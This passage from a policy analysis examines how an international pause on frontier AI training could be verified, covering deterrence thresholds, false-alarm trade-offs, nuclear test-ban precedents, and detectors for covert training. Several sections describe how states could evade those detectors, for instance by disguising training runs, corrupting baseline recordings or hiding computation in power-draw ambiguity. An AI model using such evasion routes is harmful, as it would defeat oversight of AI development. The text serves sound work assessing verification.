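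The chance of an attempt also depends on the probability of detection. A system that clears the deterrence threshold should make attempts rarer, so a government that trusts deterrence can accept a higher miss rate than one that does not. This reasoning is partly circular, because the government has to guess how its rival would behave under a monitoring system that does not exist yet.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts only missed violations, but detected ones are also dangerous in Gan's model. A missed breakout leaves one country advancing, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, while a detected one starts a race with a 40% risk. Detection protects the other country's share of power but makes a catastrophe more likely. Even with perfect detection, a 10% chance of an attempt would add 3 percentage points of risk, 30 times the tolerated 0.1%. If resuming the race is the only possible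 response, better monitoring can reduce this risk only by deterring attempts. To benefit fully from detection, governments need a response that stops the covert project without starting a race.

Under the MIRI draft, states may, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Such a response could end the danger without a race, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centers would carry serious risks.

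### When detection does not deter

Setting the threshold this way assumes that someone will respond to a detected violation. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later directed ACDA, developed the argument the next year in "After Detection—What?" As Brad Roberts (2001) summarises that article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He doubted that world opinion would do much, because people soon forget. He also thought that the injured country might let a violation pass to protect policies it considered more promising.

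Iklé distinguished restorative responses to a violation from punitive ones. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. He thought this was a weak deterrent, because the cheater can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than that, for instance because the other side starts a larger arms buildup. Iklé pointed out that the injured country then has to pay for the buildup and accept a more dangerous competition.

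In Gan's paper, the response to detected cheating is restorative, because the cheater gets the same payoff as in a race without any agreement. The following thresholds, which are not in the paper, come from changing that payoff and keeping his other numbers the same.

| What happens after detection | Cheater's payoff | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A race plus heavy penalties | 0 | 22% |
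| A race (Gan's assumption) | 1.0 | 32% |
| A response that removes only half of the cheater's advantage over a race | 2.1 | 64% |
| A response that leaves the cheater as well off as if it had complied | 2.5 | 100% |

If the response is any weaker than in the last row, even certain detection will not deter cheating. Doubt about whether a response will follow has the same effect as a weak response. If the cheater expects a response to only half of all detections, the threshold again doubles to 64%. Governments may therefore gain as much from agreeing on a reliable response as from buying better monitoring equipment. Daley suggests that they agree on graduated consequences in advance, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

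Some leaders would cheat at any plausible detection probability. Roberts notes that some states have signed arms control agreements intending to break them. A state that never preferred the pause to a race loses nothing when the race resumes, so only a punitive response can deter it. Other leaders may be overconfident about hiding a project, or may expect to be out of office before anyone finds it. The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on what the potential cheater believes, which inspectors can't measure.

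A large enough prize has a similar effect. If undetected cheating were worth 10 in Gan's model instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 83%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to react to quite small deviations.

Such an advantage could also make later penalties meaningless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that a state that dominates the world may not care how others treat it. A government's aims can also change when new leaders take office or when dominance comes within reach.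 Both problems apply to a pause. Penalties have to take effect before a violator gains the advantage, and a rival that was content to comply when it signed may later want to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie use a different model, in which two states abandon the agreement and race as soon as one detects the other cheating. They assume that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under these assumptions, cheating is worse for a state than cooperating, on average, if the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think fast detection could keep the chance below 74%, since a cheater whose rival notices immediately has only about an even chance of winning.

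Aarne and Petrie's result implies a threshold detection probability of about 52%, assuming that an undetected cheater always wins and a detected one wins half the time. The threshold rises to 89% if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, instead of 1.5 times. Aarne and Petrie do not give these percentages themselves, but they warn that their results are sensitive to the value of winning. They also treat losing the race as equal to a catastrophe, and acknowledge that states probably do not see it that way.

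Gan's 32% is therefore one point in a wide range. Both models use the same basic logic, but modest changes in what leaders want raise the threshold from about a third to almost nine-tenths.

### Compared with no agreement

A monitoring system that falls short of the assurance target may still be better than nothing. Kennedy made this argument in June 1963, four months after McNamara had made it in private. In the *Address by President Kennedy at The American University* (1963), he said that no treaty could provide absolute security against deception, but that one could still offer far more security than an uncontrolled arms race if it was enforced effectively enough and served its signers' interests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend the MIRI draft in the same way. They accept that it has costs and risks but consider racing to superintelligence riskier.

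Gan's numbers can be used to compare an agreement with a race, though he does not do this calculation himself. Suppose a country complies with an agreement that has a 32% detection probability. If its rival also complies, the country gets 1.64 after paying for monitoring. If the rival cheats, the country gets −0.13 on average, because it has paid for monitoring and has usually waited while the rival pulled ahead. A race without an agreement is worth 1.0. The agreement is therefore better than a race if the chance that the rival will cheat is below 36%. If monitoring were free, that threshold would be about 85%.

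A government that cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would accept the agreement even if it were sure that the rival would cheat, because the risk of catastrophe would be about 26%, compared with 40% in a race from the start. A government that mainly fears its rival might therefore reject a monitoring system that one that mainly fears AI would accept.

A country also has less reason to join an agreement when it expects to win the race. On Aarne and Petrie's assumptions, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and cooperation at 1, so it would not join. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% instead of 10%, it would value the race at 0.96 and would join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker country could also offer concessions to make joining worthwhile for the leader.

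Critics of weak verification can reply that a bad agreement may be worse than none, because the complying country gives up progress. The −0.13 in the calculation above reflects that loss. A country can limit the loss by keeping the ability to resume training quickly, but that readiness could make the end of the agreement more dangerous for everyone. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a pause leaves large amounts of compute ready for use, its collapse could set off an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

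## Trading false alarms against missed violations

The deterrence thresholds calculated so far assume that nobody ever accuses a compliant state. Real monitoring produces false alarms, and how many a government should accept depends on how likely its rival is to cheat and how bad a false alarm or a missed violation would be.

### Moving the threshold

Evidence of a violation comes in degrees. A data center may draw slightly more power than its declared work explains, or a lot more, and someone has to decide how large an excess justifies an accusation. The game theorist Barry O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, complains that talk of "detecting" violations obscures this decision. US intelligence, for example, used to rate verification by its detection probability alone, from "very low" confidence (up to 10%) to "high" (90% or more).

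Suppose inspectors combine all their evidence into a suspicion score. Complying states score 0 on average and cheating states score 2, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off between false alarms and missed violations arises with other numbers.

| Score that triggers an alarm | Detection probability | False alarm rate |
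|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 90% | 24% |
| 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 64% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 37% | 1% |

O'Neill calls the full set of such pairs an identification curve. It runs from never accusing anyone to always accusing. A government can move along the curve by changing its threshold, but only better evidence lets it catch more violations at the same false alarm rate. If new instruments raised the average score of cheating states to 4, a threshold of 2.33 would still produce 1% false alarms but would catch 95% of violations.

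### When to raise the alarm

Let P be the probability that the rival is cheating, given the evidence. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation, an alarm costs (1 − P) × F on average and silence costs P × M. The government should raise the alarm when silence would cost more. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M),

where π is the probability of cheating before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 10 means that the evidence would be ten times as likely to appear if the state were cheating as if it were complying.

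| Prior chance of cheating (π) | Bar if both errors are equally bad | Bar if a miss is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 4.95 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.2 |

Two officials who agree that the chance of cheating is 5% can therefore need very different evidence. An official with a bar of 19 would set the threshold on the suspicion score at 2.47, catching 32% of violations and falsely accusing 0.7% of complying states. An official with a bar of 0.95 would set it at 0.97, catching 85% of violations and falsely accusing about 16% of complying states.

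A bar below 1 also means that the official who thinks a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm should raise the alarm before seeing any evidence, and withdraw it only if the evidence points towards innocence. An official with those beliefs does not really want an agreement in which an alarm means a break with the other side.

The losses from false alarms and missed violations depend on what the government does after an alarm. O'Neill compares the outcomes of accusing and staying silent, both when the other side is cheating and when it is complying. The loss from a miss is therefore how much worse off the government is for staying silent than for accusing a cheat. This can be much less than the harm done by the violation, because an accusation may not prevent that harm. With Gan's payoffs, a country that waits while its rival cheats loses 0.4 compared with resuming the race, and one that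 resumes the race against an innocent rival loses 1.5 compared with waiting. Gan does not calculate a threshold, but his payoffs imply that a country should resume the race only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is cheating. If it initially puts the chance of cheating at 5%, reaching that threshold requires evidence about 71 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is complying.

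### Rare violations and millions of checks

In the earlier example with a 5% prior and 90% detection, an alarm was right 83% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 5% rate, it is right only about 49% of the time. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the alarm's likelihood ratio from 18, just below the decision rule's threshold of 19, to 90. Better detection would help much less. Even if the system caught every violation, its alarms would be right only 51% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate.

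These percentages apply to one overall verdict on a state. A monitoring system makes many smaller checks, and each can be wrong. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that the prototype data center for the nuclear test ban was locating nearly 100 seismic events a day. If analysts had mistaken one in a thousand of them for a possible nuclear test, they would have raised about 36 false alarms a year.

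Verifying a compute pause could involve millions of checks a day. Naci Cankaya of MIRI, who wrote *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, expects an automated system to screen that many workloads. At a million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce one false alarm a day on average. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate of about one in 365 million.

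Cankaya's appendix describes a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more chips, inspectors could verify about 11,000 of those requests. If every one passed, they could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But if glitches made one honest request in 10,000 fail, every check would pass on only about a third of days, even if the state complied perfectly.

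Inspectors can remove most random errors by repeating the check. If one honest check in 10,000 fails by chance, two in a row fail only once in 100 million. Hardware faults are rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put memory errors at about one to thirty per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, 200,000 devices would have about one error a week. Repeating the check does not remove systematic errors. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and checking software that does not allow for this may reject the same honest workload every time.

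### States react to the rule

The calculations above treat π as fixed, but states can find out how good the monitoring is and decide whether to cheat accordingly. Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s, when ACDA commissioned work on arms control inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party is meeting a legal obligation, and that party breaks it only when that serves its interests.

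Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, includes false alarms in such a game. The inspector decides whether to verify, and the state decides whether to cheat. If the state always complied, verification would produce nothing but false alarms, and the inspector would do better to stop. But if the inspector stopped, the state would cheat. As long as verification is good enough to make cheating a losing bet, the two sides settle into an equilibrium in which each is unpredictable and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. With the same symbols as before, the odds of cheating are then

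π / (1 − π) = (F / M) × (false alarm rate / detection probability).

The state cheats just often enough that the decision rule holds with equality, which leaves the inspector indifferent between verifying and not verifying.

If the two errors are equally bad, states cheat 5.3% of the time when monitoring has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% cuts cheating to 1.1%. In both cases, exactly half of alarms are correct. The 83% figure above was calculated as if states would go on cheating at the old rate after the monitoring improved. In the game they cheat less, so an alarm is no more credible than before.

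O'Neill found an even stronger effect in a game where the observer decides whether to accuse and does not know how tempted the other side is. In his example, a better indicator flags 76% of violations instead of 30%, and 10% of innocent cases instead of 20%. Cheating falls from 53% to 12%. The chance that a flagged state is guilty also falls, from 63% to 50%, because the observer now thinks cheating is unlikely. The observer is still better off on average with the better indicator, despite being less sure that a flagged state is guilty.

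O'Neill argued against the Reagan administration's demand for verification that leaves few ambiguous situations. His model suggests that doubtful alarms are a poor reason to call a monitoring system inadequate, since the alarms may be doubtful because the system deters violations so well.

Better evidence can also make cheating slightly more common. In another of O'Neill's examples, the new indicator catches about as many violations as the old one but gives half as many false flags. The observer responds by accusing more cautiously. False accusations fall from 24% to 10% of innocent cases and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both sides still prefer the new indicator.

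Avenhaus shows that the inspector can do better by always verifying and by credibly announcing the alarm threshold in advance. The best threshold is the one that causes the fewest false alarms while still leaving the state nothing to gain from cheating, and the state then complies. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about institutions, such as lenders, that audit what applicants tell them. Once audits are frequent enough to deter lying, more audits only harm honest applicants.

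This solution has a credibility problem. If the announced threshold deters every violation, both sides know that every alarm is false. The inspector would then have to accuse a state it believes is innocent, when it would do better to stay silent. O'Neill therefore does not assume that governments can bind themselves this way unless something forces them to keep their word. A treaty could do so for mild responses, such as an automatic extra inspection after an alarm, which a government would be willing to carry out even if it expected to find nothing. A promise to restart the race after every alarm would be much harder to believe.

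### What false alarms do to deterrence

A state has less reason to comply if complying does not protect it from accusation. Suppose that a false alarm ends cooperation just as a correct one does, and that a complying state has a chance α of suffering one. Complying is then worth (1 − α)C + αR instead of C, and the deterrence threshold becomes

q ≥ (T − C + α(C − R)) / (T − R).

This extension is a limiting case of Avenhaus's condition for deterrence, in which a false alarm harms an innocent state as much as a correct alarm harms a cheating one. It is not in Gan's paper, but with Gan's payoffs it gives the following thresholds.

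| Chance of a false alarm (α) | Payoff from complying | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 32% |
| 5% | 2.43 | 35% |
| 10% | 2.35 | 39% |
| 20% | 2.20 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 66% |

Here α is the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole period that q covers, which is 12 months at the start of Gan's pause. A system that makes a million checks a day could easily have an α of 20% even with a tiny error rate per check.

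The threshold rises slowly at first, but false alarms also make the pause less valuable. With Gan's monitoring costs, once α exceeds about 16%, each country loses more by deterring its rival than it gains from the pause, and both would rather race from the start. Even a small α adds up over time. If there is a 5% chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement, a ten-year pause has a 40% chance of collapsing even if nobody cheats.

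Both effects depend heavily on the assumption that a false alarm ends cooperation. If the parties could clear up false alarms with only a tenth of the harm that ending cooperation would do, the threshold at α = 20% would be 33% instead of 45%. Governments can therefore protect deterrence by making false alarms less harmful as well as rarer.

### Soviet test yields, Novaya Zemlya and Iraq

In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably tested nuclear weapons above the 150-kiloton limit set by the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. American analysts estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. O'Neill points out that a legal test of 150 kilotons could by chance have produced an estimate of 200. The estimates were also systematically too high, because the rock under the main Soviet test site transmits seismic waves better than the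 rock in Nevada, where the United States had calibrated its method.

The seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim (1997) write that research had pointed to this bias in the 1970s, but that changing the government's procedures took more than ten years of wrangling. Waiting for more Soviet tests would not have helped, because the same bias would have affected every estimate.

Another false alarm came on 16 August 1997, when seismographs picked up a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has a nuclear test site. American satellites had just detected activity there that looked like test preparations. Four days after the event, the United States formally told Russia that it was probably a Russian nuclear explosion. Russia denied this and, according to RFE/RL, demanded an apology. The event was an undersea earthquake more than 100 kilometers from the test site.

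Van der Vink and colleagues explain that the analysts had relied on a station in Finland. The delay between an event's fast and slow waves shows how far away it was, and the delay at this station matched that of a Soviet test in 1990. The earthquake and the test site happened to be almost exactly the same distance from the station. An earthquake at that spot was therefore about as likely as a test to produce the delay, so the delay's likelihood ratio was close to 1.

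The satellite images were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because Russia was allowed to run experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, and preparations for these look nearly identical to preparations for a nuclear test. The analysts treated two weak clues as strong evidence because they coincided. They also left out data from stations outside the US monitoring system. The prototype international data center used more stations and had placed the event offshore within hours.

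The government took much longer to back down. Richards and Kim report that officials were still calling the event "unresolved" in late September, even though it had been followed by an aftershock, which a small nuclear test would not have produced at a detectable size. In early November the CIA announced that the event had not been a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), it still had not decided whether the cause was an earthquake. The Federation of American Scientists counted five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 that the Defense Department had described as suspicious or problematic. Critics of the test ban used the 1997 case to argue that nobody could verify the ban, even though the seismic network had worked well.

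The false alarm over Iraq had far worse consequences. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles in the months before the invasion, and later searches found none either. The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had run a secret programme before 1991. But that history also led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of guilt. One example was the aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying for rockets, which might also have served in centrifuges.

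Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, argued in 2002 against waiting for a smoking gun that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. Her argument supports acting on weaker evidence when missing a violation would be terrible, but it doesn't weigh that harm against the harm of going to war by mistake. Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical indicators.

### Questions before sanctions

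The Novaya Zemlya mistake caused a diplomatic quarrel, while the Iraq mistake caused a war. The evidence a government needs depends on the response it is considering, because F and M differ for each one. Baker and colleagues list several ways to respond to ambiguous findings, in order of escalation.

The verifier can begin by asking for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission like the one that handled compliance questions under SALT. If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier can investigate the site more closely, for instance by checking more chips or interviewing more staff. It can then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the other side's code. In extreme cases, it can demand that some or all of the suspected state's AI data centers shut down during the investigation. The parties can also impose part of a penalty, or impose a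 penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot escape punishment by splitting a large violation into many ambiguous ones.

The next table applies the decision rule to these steps, with a 5% prior. The cost ratios are invented and do not come from Baker and colleagues.

| Response | F / M | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of cheating needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1% |
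| Focused investigation | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| More intrusive access | 0.5 | 9.5 | 33% |
| Precautionary shutdown | 1 | 19 | 50% |
| Sanctions or withdrawal | 5 | 95 | 83% |

With a bar of 0.19, the parties should ask each other questions routinely, even when nothing looks wrong. Sanctions need evidence 500 times as strong. Most suspicions would never lead to sanctions, because the early steps produce new evidence that settles them.

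Suppose that an initial check and a follow-up investigation each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of innocent states, and that the verifier accuses a state only if both indicate cheating. The combined false alarm rate is 0.25%, and the detection rate falls to 81%. If the prior probability of cheating is 5%, an accusation would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 49% after the initial check alone. These figures hold only if the two checks err independently. A second team that used the same seismic station in 1997, or the same biased formula in the 1980s, would probably have repeated the mistake.

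The steps also take time. The United States took about eleven weeks to withdraw its suspicion about Novaya Zemlya, which is almost half the length of a six-month training run. A precautionary shutdown stops any violation at the declared data centers while the investigation continues, but it is expensive for an innocent state and does not stop a violation at a secret site.

Harsher penalties can deter as much cheating with less investigation, because deterrence is roughly the chance of being caught times the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this substitution does harm when some of the accused are innocent. In their model, a firm that does not care about false accusations chooses the maximum penalty and as little checking as possible, while a planner who counts the harm to innocent people checks more and punishes less. Under a compute pause, the United States and China would each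 be both inspector and inspected, so both would have a selfish reason to prefer the planner's choice.

### Telling errors from cheating

Escalation has to end in a judgment about what caused the anomaly. Cankaya notes that a failed check of an AI workload doesn't show whether the cause was deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software (the attribution problem). Deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating.

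Cankaya proposes extensive testing before deployment to learn which false alarms are common and where they come from. The parties would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough disclosures and investigations that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify that series in the draft, and asks readers how to design one that satisfies both sides.

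Commenters on the draft doubt that this is enough. The system would partly rely on "inspector agents", AI programs that search records of a data center's work for forbidden uses. One commenter expects these agents to raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Another says a state might exploit this by keeping its violations small enough to look like ordinary errors, while the verifier learns from the false alarms to dismiss anomalies. That commenter also argues that the detector's false alarm rate limits what any escalation procedure can establish, whoever runs it, so the problem is not just political.

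Cankaya replies mainly to a related objection, that inspectors could not repeat AI computations exactly. Cankaya points out that much of the software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepts this for running models but not for training them, because each training step depends on the ones before it, so rechecking a sample would take a lot of computation. Exact repetition would remove one large source of false alarms, but it would not help an inspector agent decide whether a correctly recorded piece of work was allowed.

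As the commenters say, a single ambiguous flag may be impossible to attribute, but a large violation has to produce many. Suppose a complying state causes 100 flags a day on average, with random variation of about 10 either way, and a secret project adds five. Nobody would notice the difference in one day. After 30 days the excess would be 150 flags, or 2.7 times the normal variation for that period, and after six months the ratio would be almost seven. The verifier might therefore recognise a long violation without knowing which flags it caused, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

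This works only if the verifier knows how many flags an honest state would cause. A state that planned to cheat could run its equipment carelessly from the first day, so that a high number of flags looked normal. Testing before the agreement starts would make this harder. Baker and colleagues also note that focused investigations burden the state being investigated, which gives it a reason to keep its anomalies rare.

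## What confidence present methods can give

By late 2026, researchers had tested several ways of checking what AI chips are doing, mostly on single chips or in simulations. Many of these tests detected more than 95% of training, but that figure applies only to chips the verifier already monitors. Nobody has measured the chance of catching a state that tries to hide a large training run, so any confidence figure for a whole pause rests on expert judgment.

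### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, divide verification into two tasks. For declared compute, the verifier must confirm that a state's account of its work is true and that the models, data and code it used follow the rules. For undeclared compute, the verifier must confirm that known data centers did no other work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

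They then describe six largely independent layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Tests using ordinary chip readings, which an operator could fake |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips, to compare it with the declared work | A pilot on one rack of chips |
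| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did | Tests on single chips, and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Effectiveness unclear |

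Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but only if both sides trust the chips' suppliers. States could add taps and sensors to existing chips. The three layers that depend on people could start first because they need little new technology. They can also provide evidence about every part of the task, including hidden sites, which power meters in declared data centers can't detect.

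Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. They are optimistic because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Those answers are a good reason to fund the research, but they are much weaker evidence than a test.

### How the probabilities combine

Suppose three layers cover the same route to a violation, and each has a 50% chance of detecting the violation. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so together they detect it 87.5% of the time. But if something causes all three to miss the violation in a fifth of cases, they detect 87.5% of violations only in the other four-fifths, which is 70% overall. Even ten such layers would detect only about 80%.

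Different verification methods can fail for the same reason. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone on a covert project is loyal and well rehearsed, and two sensors can fail together if their software has the same bug.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent layers wrongly flags a complying state 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. Waiting until two of the three agree would reduce false alarms to 0.7%, but a government would then detect only 50% of violations, no better than with a single layer.

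As with nuclear safeguards, a cheater will avoid the routes that inspectors cover best. In an invented example, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting misuse of a declared data center, an 80% chance of detecting diversion of new chips, and a 30% chance of detecting the use of chips hidden before the agreement. A state that knows these numbers will use hidden chips, so the system has a 30% chance of catching it, although the average for the three routes is 68%.

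However, inspectors may get several chances to detect a violation along one route. To use hidden chips, a state has to keep them out of the records, house and power them, and keep the staff quiet. If the chances of detection at those steps were 20%, 30% and 40%, the project would escape detection at all three about 34% of the time. A verification system's overall chance of catching a violation is therefore about the same as its chance along the least covered route, which can be considerably higher than the chance that its weakest sensor detects anything.

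### Telling training from permitted work

A pause that allows inference needs a way to distinguish it from training. Power use during training follows a repeating pattern, because calculating, exchanging results and updating the weights each draw a different amount.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises training from readings chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip and taught the classifier using 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. An operator could falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-proof chips.

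An outside probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they gave their classifier examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200, but recorded only the operator's declared work and then flagged anything that looked different, so this method needs no examples of forbidden work.

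A meter on the power supply of a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. The program looks for the roughly once-a-second cycle in power use that a large training run produces, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

| Test | Training detected | Detected under the hardest disguise tested | False alarms |
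|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, readings from chips | 98.9% of runs | 43% | 3.1% of runs that were not training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% of all work classified correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Part of the 3% misclassified |
| Kimpson, probe on one chip | All 188 hidden episodes | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |
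| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data center | At least 96% within five minutes | 87% after a day | 1% per five minutes, or 0.1% per day for the daily figure |

The column for the hardest disguise matters more than the one before it, because a cheater can choose the disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved the classifier. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of its training data. It recognised 92% of the disguised work on average, but less than 90% in five families. A state's engineers could run the same kind of experiment in private and use only the disguise that worked best.

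Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights. The rule raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98%, but they designed it after seeing which disguise was hard to detect. The range of 48 to 88% is therefore a better guide to how well the classifier would detect a disguise its designers had not thought of.

Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's test slowed training by 28 to 69%. At 69%, a six-month run would take more than a year and a half, which gives every other verification layer more time to detect it. In the data center simulation, the most effective disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a small experiment, the operator needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

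That disguise also makes a daily detection rate hard to extend to a longer period. If an 87% chance of detection applied independently each day, the chance of detection over two days would be 98%. But Kimpson and colleagues found that 25 of the 200 simulated runs were so well hidden that their test would never flag them. Detection would therefore level off at about 87.5%, even over months of monitoring.

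Kimpson's result looks the best of the four, but its limits are also the clearest. The trial used one chip and one small model, and the disguises were not adapted to the detector. The declared work lasted 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for nearly all of it. It ran inference for only 28 minutes, without a false alarm, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitors on 1,000 chips would raise about 2,700 a day. An alarm means only that the work did not match the declaration, so the response to most alarms would have to begin with a question to the operator.

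The detector can also fail without anyone noticing. It depends on a recording of honest work made on the operator's own chip, and if the operator corrupts that recording, the detector may miss hidden training and raise no alarms. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't prove compliance. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them on several days, and regularly test the detector with known training that resembles the declared work.

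None of the four tests closely resembles a frontier training run on 100,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips, but they used at most eight chips at a time. Nobody has published a test with an outside meter on a real data center whose operator was trying to hide something. The simulation shows that innocent work with a regular cycle can trigger the alarm, and that equipment for smoothing a site's power use, which operators may install to protect the grid, could erase the signal.

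### Measuring how much work the chips did

A compute limit also requires a way to measure how much computation is done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw is a poor measure, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same amount of energy can therefore support very different amounts of computation.

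In the worst case, a meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity, according to a calculation based on measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the share falls to 5.9% under the strictest assumptions.

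Suppose these shares also held for a site with 100,000 H100s. Over six months, a cheat could hide a run of about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in the worst case, more than any limit proposed so far. In the strictest case, a cheat could hide about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the loosest proposed bans but 90 times the MIRI limit. The method is designed to overstate rather than understate what a cheat could hide, so the real amounts are probably smaller. Still, a power meter alone could not verify a compute cap at a large site that stayed in use.

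The 5.9% figure depends on rerunning declared work, which engineers are only starting to try. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps on a rack of H200s. The taps record the data entering and leaving the rack, and other chips repeat the work so that the results can be compared. Amodo also supplied the equipment for both single-chip probe tests, so much of the experimental evidence comes from one firm's hardware.

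Real data centers have more hardware failures than a test rack, and each failure makes it harder to tell errors from cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

### Where confidence rests on judgment

The evidence is weakest for detecting hidden sites, although a determined state may choose to use them. The estimate that facilities become hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends largely on one image classifier. Plan A's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips is a forecast. Nobody has measured how often an AI engineer would report a secret government project, and a good experiment is hard to imagine because volunteers would face far less risk than a real whistleblower.

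Expert opinions are also less independent than the number of reports suggests. Baker helped write both of Kimpson's data center studies, and Kulp, another author of the six-layer report, also worked on the first probe test. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post on Cankaya's blog, describes the research community and its demonstrations as in their infancy and short of talent, funding and coordination. A small field can be right, but agreement among its members is weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be.

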